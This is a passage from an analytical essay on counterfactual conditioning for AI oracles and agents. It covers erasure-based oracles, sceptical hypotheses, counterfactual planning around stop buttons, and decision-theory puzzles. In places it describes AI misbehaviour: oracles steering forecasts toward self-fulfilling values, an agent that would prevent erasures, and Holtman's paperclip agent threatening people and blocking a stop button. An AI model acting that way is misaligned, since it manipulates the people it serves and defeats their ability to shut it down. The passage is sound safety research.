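The table gives the values of p that a designer would need if s is 10⁻⁹.

| How strongly the evidence favours the sceptical hypotheses (L) | p for equal shares | p for a sceptical share of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no contrary evidence) | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁷ |
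| 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻³ | 10% |
| 10¹⁰ (the afternoon of messages) | impossible | impossible |

In the last row, even equal shares would require p to be greater than 1. An erasure rate of 1% would be enough for equal shares against the forger alone, whose prior was 10⁻¹², but a designer also has to allow for all the other deceivers.

The bound also depends on the question. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which is about predictors that people use by telling them what to assume, gives a later version of Christiano's point. It warns that if we tell a good predictor to assume strange observations, it may respond with strange worlds. It also argues that deceptive agents are more likely to manipulate the future than the present, because more powerful AIs will probably exist by then. If s is a hundred times higher for a question about 2050 than for one about next week,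 p must be a hundred times higher too.

A designer might prefer to lower s by making the agent extremely confident in its model of the world. Christiano expected this to cause strange behaviour, although he didn't explain how. One likely reason is that such confidence would also suppress ordinary doubts. Suppose an agent gives a faulty thermometer a probability of 10⁻³⁰, almost as low as a demon's, and gives a freak cold spell in July a probability of 10⁻²⁰. If its thermometer breaks and reads −60°C, the agent will be almost certain that the cold is real and will predict a ruined harvest, whereas a normal agent would replace the thermometer. The confident agent would make such mistakes all the time, even when nobody had asked it to suppose anything. Raising p seems safer, since the designer would lose only some answers.

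### What people would do if the event happened

Christiano worried more that people would panic if X happened, and that the agent would plan around their panic. He concluded that it is better not to condition on extremely unlikely events, but saw nothing wrong in general with conditioning on reasonably likely ones.

People might also respond to the supposed event by trying again. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, want to limit an AI's effects by penalising it for differences between the actual world and a world in which it never switched on. To make the second world possible, they send the "on" signal through noise that has a tiny chance of blocking it. They acknowledge that if the signal were blocked, people would probably try to switch the AI on again. The comparison would then fail, because the world that is supposed to have no AI would have one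 after a short delay.

Trying again would also spoil the counterfactual oracle, so Armstrong and O'Rourke tell operators never to put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure. In their toy market, the company would earn 6 with no public forecast. If the operators responded to an erasure by publishing a second oracle's forecast of 6, the company would earn 7.8. The first oracle can foresee this, so it forecasts 7.8, and people read that forecast in the usual case where no erasure happens. If the operators are willing to ask a third oracle, the first one's forecast rises to 8.88, and if they would keep asking forever, it approaches the self-fulfilling 10.5.

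Two firms could cause the same problem even if neither asks twice. If each has its own oracle and random numbers, then when one firm erases its oracle's forecast, the other firm's forecast is usually still public. Each oracle learns to predict what happens when investors read the other's forecast, and if investors respond to either forecast in the same way, both oracles again drift towards 10.5. The firms could prevent this by sharing a random draw, so that they erase their forecasts together.

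Armstrong proposes to prevent surprise by making the rare event indistinguishable from a more common one. For example, the signal that switches on the AI might have to pass two stages. The first stage blocks 1% of signals, the second blocks one in a million, and people can't tell which stage blocked a signal. When a signal fails to arrive, they will be about 99.99% sure that the first stage blocked it. They won't conclude that their models of the world are badly wrong, and they may have agreed beforehand not to try again, since a 1% chance is worth planning for. The AI supposes that the second stage blocked the signal, but it expects people to behave as they would if the first stage had.

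This makes people's behaviour easier to predict, but it doesn't help with sceptical hypotheses, because the AI is still supposing a one-in-a-million event. It is also unclear what the rarer event adds. The designers already accept losing 1% of their attempts, so they could have the AI suppose a failure at the first stage. With an s of 10⁻⁹, the sceptical share would then fall from 0.1% to one in ten million. Armstrong rules out using his method when the unlikely outcome would be extremely dangerous, since its success depends on people taking that outcome calmly.

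The people consulted also need practice. Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* describes a machine that consults a person about perhaps one decision in 100,000, and otherwise acts on its prediction of what that person would have said. Someone who is consulted once a century may have forgotten how to do the job. But if one person supervises a thousand machines that each make a thousand decisions a day, they will get about ten questions a day, enough to stay in practice while leaving time to think about each one.

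The operators may also have to act when X happens. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that if the operators ask the oracle whether a medical treatment will work and its answer is erased, they must still test the treatment without the answer to guide them. Otherwise there is no true result to compare with the prediction, and the oracle has no incentive to predict accurately.

### The counterfactual oracle's reward and training

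The oracle's reward is

R = I_X · S(F, o)

F is the quantity that the operators ask about, and o is the oracle's answer. I_X is 1 if the system erases the answer and 0 if people read it. S is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the oracle gets the highest expected score by reporting the average value it expects. The usual example is S = −(F − o)², for which the expected reward is

−P(X) · [Var(F | X) + (E(F | X) − o)²]

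The answer affects neither P(X) nor the variance, so the oracle does best by setting o equal to E(F | X).

With this scoring rule, the oracle gets zero when people read its answer and usually less than zero when they don't, so it would prevent erasures if it could. This is another reason to use an event it can't influence. Adding a constant to the score would reduce this incentive without changing the best answer.

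In Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment with the 26 companies, the neural network had one hidden layer of 128 units. It took a label for one company as input and produced a profit forecast. After an erasure, the first company earned 25, the second 24, and so on down to 0. The network received feedback only after erasures.

Its error on public forecasts never fell to zero, because even a perfectly trained network forecasts the erased profit, and the company then earns 1.3 times that amount. If the operators ask about all the companies equally often, the average squared error should settle at about 19.

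The experiment provides no evidence about sceptical hypotheses, because the network cannot represent a forger or a leak and each training episode ends before any messages could arrive.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that answers like these describe the wrong world, because people who ask an oracle a question know that they will read the answer and don't need a forecast that assumes they won't. He proposes that the oracle report a range of values, chosen by a fixed rule so that it can't choose among self-fulfilling answers. In simple cases, the range runs from the value that would occur if the oracle gave no answer to the self-fulfilling value reached by repeatedly publishing a forecast and correcting it. For our company, the range is 6 to 10.5.

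Heitzig's rule doesn't require anyone to suppose an unlikely event, so it gives sceptical hypotheses no advantage. But the oracle has to estimate how people would react to many answers it will never give, and it gets data only from the answer it does give. Heitzig lists this as an open question. The range is also wide, and an investor might find the single figure of 6 more useful as long as she knows what it means.

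In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training a predictor on a fixed set of data, so that the effects of its answers never influence its training. They draw on an earlier counterfactual design, but they don't need erasures to prevent this influence. The predictor is meant to approximate a Bayesian posterior, so Christiano's lower bound would still apply if a user told it to assume something extremely improbable.

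### Rarer erasures and slower learning

Dai describes an erasure as the selection of an episode for training, so the probability of erasure determines how fast the oracle learns. In the 26-company market, the network must be trained on erased questions about every company, because it can learn almost nothing about the others from one company's label. If the operators pick companies at random, it takes about 100 erasures on average before every company has come up. This is a minimum, since a network usually has to be trained on each example many times.

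| Chance of erasure | Questions needed for 100 erasures | Time at 1,000 questions a day | Sceptical share if s = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 10 days | 0.00001% |
| One in 10,000 | 1 million | 2.7 years | 0.001% |
| One in a million | 100 million | 270 years | 0.1% |
| One in a billion | 100 billion | 270,000 years | 50% |

The design lets the operators speed this up a little by asking about all 26 companies at once and erasing all the answers together. But if the market changes, the oracle has to start learning again, and Dai warns that it might perform very badly in the meantime.

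Doctors face a similar trade-off with scores that predict a patient's risk of illness. Treating patients with high scores makes them less likely to fall ill, so a score updated on the results will underestimate their risk. In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) propose setting aside a group of patients whose treatment the score does not guide. The group has to be large enough to learn from, but its members lose the benefit of the score. They prove that with a well-chosen group size, the total cost for N patients need grow only in proportion to N^(2/3), so it would be four times as large for eight times as many patients.

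A simple model gives the same rate and shows how large the group should be. Suppose that each patient in a group of n costs 1, and that errors in the score cost each of the others about 1/√n. The total is roughly

n + N / √n

which is lowest when n = (N/2)^(2/3). For a million patients, the best group has about 6,300 members, or 0.6%. For a billion patients, it is 0.06%. Under the same assumptions, an oracle's operators should choose an erasure rate of one in a million only if they plan to ask about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ questions.

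For a system that learns mainly from erased answers, the need for data thus sets a much higher minimum probability for X than sceptical hypotheses do. A more capable system could learn enough from fewer erasures. Arbital gives the example of a machine that hears someone say "Please be careful with those boxes" and infers that this person would object to a plan that involves dropping them, without ever having seen a dropped box. A designer with such a system might be tempted to make X extremely rare. But that system is also more likely to be able to represent elaborate deceivers, so Christiano's bound matters most when the need for data no longer keeps the probability of X above it.

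### Stopping before contrary evidence arrives

No erasure rate is high enough to outweigh the evidence from an afternoon of detailed messages, so the designer has to make sure that the agent never sees them. The counterfactual oracle meets this requirement because its operators switch it off before they read its answer, and nobody replies to an answer that the system has erased.

A designer who wants to leave the agent running for longer can calculate how much contrary evidence it can safely take in. To keep the sceptical share below 1%, L must stay below

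p / (99 · s)

With an s of 10⁻⁹ and an erasure rate of one in 10,000, the limit is about 1,000. The agent reaches it after three independent observations that are each ten times more probable if someone is deceiving it. At an erasure rate of one in a million, the limit is about ten, so one such observation is enough. Suppose a forger would be sure to send a short thank-you note that an ordinary leak would produce one time in 10,000. The note is then 10,000 times more probable under forgery, which exceeds both limits. Since designers can't measure s or L accurately, they would do better to stop the agent at the first opportunity than to aim for the limit.

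An example from Armstrong and Levinstein shows how the same design can work for an agent that only calculates but fail for one that can observe its surroundings. An asteroid is heading for Earth, and two AIs, Alice and Bob, have to aim a laser at it. Alice calculates the horizontal coordinate and Bob the vertical one. Each cares only about the worlds where the other is switched off. In those worlds the laser will miss because it lacks the second coordinate, so a correct answer has little effect, and an AI told to keep its impact low can give it. In fact both AIs are on, and the laser hits the asteroid.

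If Alice and Bob are robots that can move around, each will see that the other is on. Armstrong and Levinstein expect them to invent complicated explanations for this, and say that their behaviour is then likely to become undefined. By the calculations in the earlier sections, their behaviour would still be defined as long as some explanation remained possible. But it would depend on things nobody has measured, such as how probable Alice considers a hologram of Bob, which is hardly better for the designer. The designer can avoid this problem by collecting both coordinates and switching the AIs off before they can meet.

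Armstrong proposes resetting an oracle that has already found out that people read its answer. The reset need not erase everything the oracle knows, because each new question comes with a new random draw, and X becomes the erasure of the new answer. A thank-you note for yesterday's forecast is strong evidence that people read it, but is not evidence of whether the system will erase today's forecast. The oracle can therefore keep the note and learn from it how people respond to forecasts.

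This works only if the oracle's goal no longer depends on yesterday's question. If the oracle maximises its total reward over many questions, the reward for a three-month forecast may be still to come when it reads the note. In that case, it will still value only the worlds where the system erased that forecast. The designers can reward it for one question at a time, but Dai warns that training might produce a system with some other goal.

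A designer can make a fresh draw only if they can repeat the event. The designer of the two robots can't, because Alice has to suppose that Bob is off for as long as she works beside him. Unless someone changes her goals, she will go through the same kind of sequence as the Kennedy agent, and she may spend a long time believing in a conspiracy, or acting as if she did, before her behaviour becomes normal again.

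## Choosing what to hold fixed when supposing the event

Alice has to infer a conspiracy only because she still treats what she sees of Bob as evidence while supposing that he is off. A person asked to suppose the same thing would probably set that evidence aside, as the planner in the flood exercise sets aside the dry street. The instruction "suppose X" is therefore incomplete, because it doesn't specify which other facts change along with X, and some ways of completing it lead to conspiracy hypotheses.

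In *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow?*, Armstrong compares four ways of completing it, using a murder trial with characters from *Romeo and Juliet*. RM is on trial for killing Tybalt C. A journalist giving evidence blurts out that RM took part in a street brawl with the Capulet gang. The judge interrupts to say that the conviction is spent (too old to count against RM) and tells the jurors to act as if he had not taken part. Without this instruction, the remark would be very damaging, because anyone who joined the brawl is almost certainly of bad character and, given the other evidence, a man of bad character is almost certainly guilty.

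The jurors are willing to obey. But they heard what the journalist and the judge said, and both were unlikely to have said it about a man who had stayed at home.

### Keeping the evidence

Under the evidential reading, the jurors condition on RM not having been in the brawl and keep everything they have observed, as the agents in the earlier sections do when they suppose X. The jurors then have to explain the remark, and the best explanation may be a vast conspiracy that pressured the journalist and the judge.

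Suppose a conspiracy against RM has a prior of 10⁻⁴ and would be certain to produce the remark. If there was neither a brawl nor a conspiracy, the journalist might still have made the remark by mistake, with a chance of 10⁻⁶. Once the jurors rule out the brawl, two products remain:

- conspiracy: 10⁻⁴ × 1 = 10⁻⁴
- no conspiracy: about 1 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁶

The probability of a conspiracy is about 99%. This affects the verdict, because conspirators have little reason to frame a guilty man. If the jurors think RM is 60% likely to be guilty without a conspiracy but only 5% likely with one, the probability of his guilt falls to 0.99 × 5% + 0.01 × 60%, or about 5.6%. The judge wanted the remark to make no difference, but it leaves the jurors thinking that RM is very probably innocent.

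Armstrong then adds a second piece of evidence, a tattoo that identifies RM as a member of the Montague gang. The jurors know that everyone in that gang took part in the brawl. If RM did not take part, he can't be a member, so the jurors need another explanation for the tattoo. They might come to believe in a mad tattooist who tattoos people in their sleep. If things that strange are happening around RM, perhaps he is innocent of the murder too.

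The tattooist becomes the leading explanation only because the jurors are certain that every member took part. Suppose instead that one member in a thousand missed the brawl through illness, that a man like RM has a one in a hundred chance of being a member, and that the tattooist has a prior of one in a billion. Multiplying the first two figures gives 10⁻⁵ for an absent member, which makes him 10,000 times more probable than the tattooist. A little doubt about the rule that connects the tattoo to the brawl therefore removes the problem. Similar doubt would not remove the conspiracy, because the calculation above already allowed for an innocent mistake.

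### Cutting the links to the causes

The causal reading uses an operation that the computer scientist Judea Pearl devised for diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. The jurors delete the arrows leading into the brawl, keep those leading out of it, and set the brawl to "did not happen".

If gang membership is a cause of the brawl, this gets rid of the mad tattooist. RM's absence from the brawl no longer implies anything about his membership, so the jurors can accept that the tattoo is genuine. They then believe that RM is in the gang, that everyone in the gang took part, and that RM did not. Armstrong calls these beliefs inelegant, but that understates the problem, since they can't all be true.

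The vast conspiracy hypothesis remains, because the remark is an effect of the brawl and so the arrow from the brawl to the remark stays in place. Jurors who still count the remark as evidence arrive at the same 99% as before.

The result also depends on how the diagram is drawn. If the brawl was an initiation ceremony, taking part in it made RM a member, so the arrow runs from the brawl to membership and the jurors don't delete it. When they suppose that RM wasn't in the brawl, they conclude that he never joined, and they again explain his tattoo by a mad tattooist. Armstrong thinks this is a general difficulty, because most laws of physics work equally well in both directions of time and one can often draw an arrow either way. For everyday events the order in time usually helps. If RM already had the tattoo a year before the brawl, the brawl did not cause it. But a designer who gives an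 AI a diagram with thousands of arrows could easily get some of them wrong, and each mistake might bring back a sceptical hypothesis like the mad tattooist.

### Changing the observations as well

Both of these readings require the jurors to reconcile the supposition with everything they have seen, but the closest-world reading does not. Under that reading, the judge has asked them to imagine a world they know is not the real one, so they may change a few observations too, as long as they change as little as possible. They imagine that RM was not in the brawl, that he has no tattoo, and that neither the journalist nor the judge mentioned a brawl. Nothing in that world needs a conspiracy or a mad tattooist to explain it, so both remain as improbable as before the trial.

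In the numerical example, ignoring the remark returns the probability of a conspiracy to its prior of 10⁻⁴. Supposing that nobody made the remark lowers it to zero, because the conspiracy was certain to produce the remark. This difference is negligible here, but it would matter if the jurors had good independent evidence of a conspiracy, because supposing that nobody made the remark would force them to disregard that evidence.

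To apply this reading, an agent needs a measure of distance between worlds, which Armstrong leaves for later work. A simple rule would be to ignore any observation that is, say, more than ten times as probable if X failed as if X happened. That would exclude the journalist's remark. But suppose the jurors have also seen 20 minor, independent pieces of evidence, each only twice as probable if RM was in the brawl as if he wasn't. The rule would keep them all, and together they favour the brawl by a factor of about a million. Jurors supposing that RM wasn't in the brawl would need to explain this evidence as much as they needed to explain the remark.

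Ignoring an observation also discards any useful information it contains. Suppose a message thanks the oracle for its forecast and mentions that the company's factory has burned down. The oracle should ignore the thanks, which nobody would have sent if the answer had gone unread. It should still take the fire into account, because the fire would have happened whether or not anyone read the answer. This requires a rule that can keep part of a message and discard the rest.

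A reader of Armstrong's post proposes instead that the AI create a subagent and give it only a list of approved observations, so that it never learns of the journalist's outburst. Human jurors can't do this, because the remark will already have changed how they see the rest of the trial. The proposal would prevent the conspiracy if somebody draws up the list correctly. The list would have to leave out the judge's reaction and any later testimony that only makes sense to someone who knows about the brawl.

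### Reasoning as someone who knows less

Changing a couple of observations is a small adjustment. But a juror who is an old friend of RM might have watched him plan the brawl for days, seen it happen, and later received videos of it. To imagine that RM stayed at home, this juror would have to imagine a large part of his own life going differently. The Kennedy agent would be in a similar position after years of investigation.

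For such cases, Armstrong suggests the closest-model reading, in which the juror asks how he would have understood the instruction if he had been an ordinary juror judging a stranger. From that point of view, the brawl only reflects badly on the character of the accused. The juror can then leave it out of his assessment as easily as anyone else, without having to suppose a conspiracy or a tattooist.

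Armstrong compares the friend to an expert. Most people can easily suppose that the dinosaurs died out 55 million years ago. A palaeontologist finds it much harder, because she knows the date is about 66 million years ago and everything she has studied depends on it. If she changed only the date and kept the rest of her knowledge, she would have to explain away all the fossils she has studied in her career. Conditioning therefore goes wrong more badly for a well-informed agent than for an ignorant one, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to give a very capable AI this kind of instruction.

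The difficulty with this reading is that there are many ways to know less, and the right one depends on why somebody asked for the supposition. A television commentator may have claimed that the dinosaurs died out 55 million years ago. If the palaeontologist only has to suppose that the commentator is accurate and researches her claims, the palaeontologist can set aside what she knows about fossils and think about the commentator. If she has to suppose that palaeontologists have concealed the true date, the supposition includes a conspiracy, and she should reason about it as an outsider would. At a trial, the aim is to treat the accused fairly, so the juror should forget what he knows about RM's past but still use what he knows about knives.

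A reader replied that most of the difficulty lies in this last step, since nobody has explained how a program would find the model that common sense implies. That seems right. The closest-model reading describes how sensible people follow such an instruction, but it is not yet a procedure a designer could give an agent.

### Small miracles and different pasts

Philosophers face the same choice when they ask what would have happened if some event had gone differently. They have mostly discussed deterministic worlds, where the laws of nature and the initial conditions of the universe together determine everything that happens. If RM had stayed at home in such a world, the laws or the initial conditions would have had to be different.

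Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, keeps the past as it was until shortly before the event and then allows a small miracle, a minor local violation of the actual laws. A few neurons in RM's brain fire differently and he goes home. From then on the laws apply as usual, so RM is not convicted and the journalist has no conviction to blurt out. If he got his tattoo before the brawl, he still has it. The jurors could use this as a rough measure of distance for the closest-world reading.

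Bennett (1984), in *Counterfactuals and temporal direction*, discusses a well-known difficulty for theories of this kind. Most people accept that if President Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a world war. But in one possible world, he presses it and then a second small miracle stops the signal in the wire. That world looks far more like ours than one with a nuclear war, so these theories seem to imply that the sentence is false.

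Lewis replies that the second miracle would not make the world match ours again. Nixon's fingerprints would still be on the button, and light from the scene would still be travelling into space. Removing every trace would take a large and widespread miracle, which Lewis treats as a much greater departure from the actual world than a war. If we apply his view to the oracle, someone who imagines an erasure should let its consequences follow, and shouldn't also imagine a forger who makes it look as if people read the answer.

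The timing of the miracle matters too. *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, a blog post, takes an example from Bennett in which a dam bursts and sweeps away several cars on the valley road. If there had been no cars on the road at that moment, nobody would have died. But if we change nothing before then, the cars vanish while people are driving them, and we should also expect an official inquiry into their disappearance. To avoid this, we have to change the past slightly earlier, so that the drivers never set out. Similarly, a juror who removes RM from the middle of the brawl should also expect the Capulets to be puzzled by his disappearance.

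Other philosophers, including Bennett and Cian Dorr, allow no miracle and let the past differ instead. The differences go back to the beginning of the universe, although they may be microscopic for almost all of that time. This hardly matters for the jurors, since a slightly different arrangement of particles billions of years ago gives nobody a motive to frame RM.

Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, shows that the choice can matter for decisions. He considers causal decision theory, which recommends the action that would bring about the best results. You are certain that the laws are deterministic and that nothing ever violates them. You can take one of two bets:

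| | No miracle ever happens | A miracle happens |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | $10 | $0 |
| Bet B | $1 | $11 |

You should obviously take A. But suppose Lewis is right that choosing differently would have involved a miracle. If you are going to take A and win $10, then taking B would have involved a miracle and paid $11. If you are going to take B and win $1, then taking A would have involved a miracle and paid nothing. Either way, B seems better by a dollar, so a causal decision theorist takes it and gets $1 instead of $10. Someone who lets the past differ makes the same mistake if the bets are about the initial conditions of the universe.

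Gallow wants to keep both the laws and the past fixed. He evaluates this kind of supposition with a causal model, holding constant everything the supposed event does not influence and letting the event's effects vary. Your choice influences neither the laws nor the initial conditions, so they stay fixed and you take A in both cases.

It seems to follow that the laws and the past would both have been the same if you had chosen differently, which is impossible in a deterministic world. Gallow avoids this conclusion by rejecting the inference that combines the two claims. He requires that the variables in a model can vary independently. Your choice, the laws and the past can't, because any two of them may restrict the third, so no correct model contains all three. His theory therefore doesn't settle whether either the laws or the past would have changed if you had chosen differently.

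The blog post objects that this makes Gallow's advice incomplete in an odd way. You should accept one deal that pays if the laws are unbroken and another that pays if the past is as you think. But if somebody combines the two into a single deal, it is unclear whether you should accept it. Gallow thinks it really is unclear, because nobody knows whether the combined fact is under your control. This is a serious drawback of staying consistent with our intuitions, although few people will ever face such a deal.

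His rule about what to hold constant is more useful for the trial than his treatment of determinism. By that rule, the remark should vary because it is an effect of the brawl, but the jurors should leave the probability of the conspiracy where the actual evidence put it, because the conspiracy is not an effect of the brawl. If they thought the brawl was 50% likely before the remark, they now give the conspiracy a probability of about 0.02%, and should keep that figure when they suppose that RM stayed at home.

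| What the jurors do with the remark when they suppose there was no brawl | Probability of a conspiracy |
|---|---|
| Keep it as evidence | 99% |
| Update on it first, then let it disappear along with the brawl | 0.02% |
| Ignore it from the start | 0.01% |
| Suppose that nobody made it | 0% |

Armstrong's causal reading gave 99% because the jurors removed the brawl but held one of its effects fixed. An agent that values only the worlds where X happened does the same thing whenever it sees evidence that X didn't happen.

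With a random number generator, the oracle's designer doesn't have to choose between a miracle and a noticeably different past, at least until contrary evidence arrives.

### Writing the event into a separate planning model

An agent that never uses its supposition to interpret evidence would not need to explain the messages. Holtman (2021) designs such agents in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, for hypothetical AI systems that can match people at general problem solving. The agent learns a model of its surroundings from everything it observes, without supposing anything. Each time it has to act, it builds a second model for planning, which projects the future from its best estimate of the present. The designer makes X true in this planning model. The agent finds the best action in the planning model and performs it in the real world.

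Holtman's main example is an emergency stop button. In the planning model, the agent keeps working after somebody presses the button, so it has no direct reason to guard the button, even if it predicts that somebody is about to press it. In the real world, a separate mechanism stops the agent as soon as anyone presses the button.

He designs an oracle in the same way. In its planning model, people always see a blank screen, so it predicts what will happen if nobody reads its answer. If people do read the answer and spend an afternoon sending it messages, the learning system correctly records that they read it. When the next question arrives, the oracle builds a new planning model in which the screen is blank from now on. Because this model only runs forward from the present, it doesn't have to explain how people could have discussed an answer they didn't see, and the probability of the forger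 stays at one in a trillion.

This oracle also works without any real erasures, so the designer doesn't have to keep the probability of a random event above Christiano's lower bound. The drawback is that the oracle depends entirely on the two models.

Holtman assumes that the learned model becomes approximately right, and he calls a learning system reasonable if it eventually becomes accurate enough for the application. The model has to be right about every combination of situation and action, including those that have never occurred. This requirement is hard for the oracle to meet because the screen is never blank in reality, so it has no examples to learn from. Holtman suggests using occasions when people read the answer to a different question, which told them nothing about the present one. This is sensible if the questions are unrelated, but if the other answer was about a competitor,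 investors may have reacted to it in ways they would not react to a blank screen. The designer could also occasionally blank the screen at random, but this brings back the trade-off between lost answers and slow learning.

The designer must also be able to find X in the planning model. This is easy for a blank screen, because the oracle's output is an input to the model and the designer only has to replace it. The rest of the model can be almost a black box. Writing "Bob is off" into the planning model of the robot Alice is much harder, because the model would have to list physical objects in a recognisable form. Holtman considers such edits, for example adding an imaginary barrier around the agent's computer. But Alice acts in the real world, so if her designer deletes Bob from the planning model, she may walk into him. If the designer marks him as motionless instead, she will plan a route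 around a position he has since left.

The agent's knowledge of itself creates a further risk. A learned model might include a description of the agent's own computer and predict the agent's behaviour from that description instead of from the action the planner is considering. Holtman points out that such a model could fit every past observation perfectly and still fail his standard, because it would be wrong about actions the agent did not take. The model might also contain the real stopping mechanism. The agent would then expect to stop when somebody pressed the button, even though its designer believed the planning model left that mechanism out.

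Even an accurate planning model contains people who react to X. If they press the stop button and nothing happens, they may become alarmed. Holtman describes simulations from his earlier work in which the people in a planning model physically attack an agent because they have no working way to correct it. This is a version of Christiano's worry about panic, and the agent may prepare in the real world for a fight that nobody there plans to start.

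The people in the model can also give the agent an indirect reason to control the button. Holtman imagines an agent whose goal is to make paperclips and that considers threatening people until they help. Its model may predict that threats work better if it first blocks access to the button. He concludes that a design like this lowers the risk without removing it, and that a powerful agent would need several independent safety mechanisms.

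### Newcomb's problem

An agent also supposes things when it compares its options, since it will perform only one of them. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, give an example in which conditioning also misleads the agent. The agent is almost certain to choose a poor action, and will choose the best one only if a cosmic ray hits its hardware. If it conditions on choosing the best action, it concludes that a cosmic ray has damaged it and that it should pay a large sum to be reset. The best action then looks expensive, so the agent may reject it.

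Like the mad tattooist, the cosmic ray is a strange cause inferred from a supposed event. If the agent cuts the links between the action and its causes, it no longer infers the cosmic ray. The agent also has no later evidence to explain, because the action has had no effects yet. The causal reading therefore suits an agent's own choices much better than it suited the jurors, and causal decision theory applies it to those choices.

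But it has a well-known drawback in Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A very reliable predictor put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and otherwise left the box empty. A causal decision theorist reasons that her choice can't change what is already in the box, so she takes both. The predictor will almost always have foreseen this, so she almost always gets only $1,000.

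Nate Soares, a researcher at MIRI, raised this as an objection in the comments under the post in which Armstrong proposed random events as counterfactuals. Suppose the predictor is correct unless some random event happens, and that the agent chooses as if the event had happened. Its choice then tells it nothing about the opaque box. Let q be the chance that the box is full in that case. The expected winnings are

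- opaque box only: q × $1,000,000
- both boxes: q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

The agent takes both boxes whatever q is. When the predictor is correct, as it usually is, this loses the agent $999,000. Soares concluded that the method basically implements causal decision theory. Christiano agreed, and had posted his own implementation of that theory based on the same idea.

Many decision theorists would not regard this as an objection. *On Functional Decision Theory* defends taking both boxes even when both are transparent, because you are certain to get $1,000 more than if you took one. The post considers taking one box irrational, but accepts that almost everyone who does so ends up with a million. Soares and Fallenstein reply with a case in which an agent plays a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself. If both cooperate, each gets 2; if both defect, each gets 1;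 if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. For any fixed probability p that the copy cooperates, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1, so a causal decision theorist defects. Its copy does the same, so each gets 1 when they could have had 2.

Going back to conditioning would win the million, but it would lose money in other cases. In another of their cases, an agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the agent perfectly finds out whether there is a scandal. He demands $100 million only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent won't pay. An agent that conditions on its own choice pays, because paying is evidence that there is no scandal. It therefore receives the demand 99.6% of the time and loses about $100.2 million on average.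 An agent that never pays loses only $0.6 million on average, because it receives the demand only when there is a scandal, and refusing to pay doesn't make a scandal more likely.

Armstrong at first did not see what his proposal had to do with causal decision theory. Soares explained that an agent facing its copy, to predict what the world would be like if it defected, must decide whether to change the copy's action too or hold it constant. Armstrong replied that he had only ever meant the method for counterfactuals about events other than the agent's own decision. His example was a button that changes an AI's goals. The designers make the change depend on both the button and a random event, and have the AI suppose that the random event prevents the change, rather than that nobody presses the button.

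The reply resolves the objection for events of this kind, because an agent can suppose that the button fails and still use any decision theory to compare its options in that world. What the agent supposes and how it compares its options are separate questions unless X determines whether somebody else's prediction of the agent is correct. For example, inspectors might decide how much freedom to give an agent by predicting what it will do. If the designer has the agent suppose that their prediction was a random guess, it will see no benefit in being predictably well behaved.
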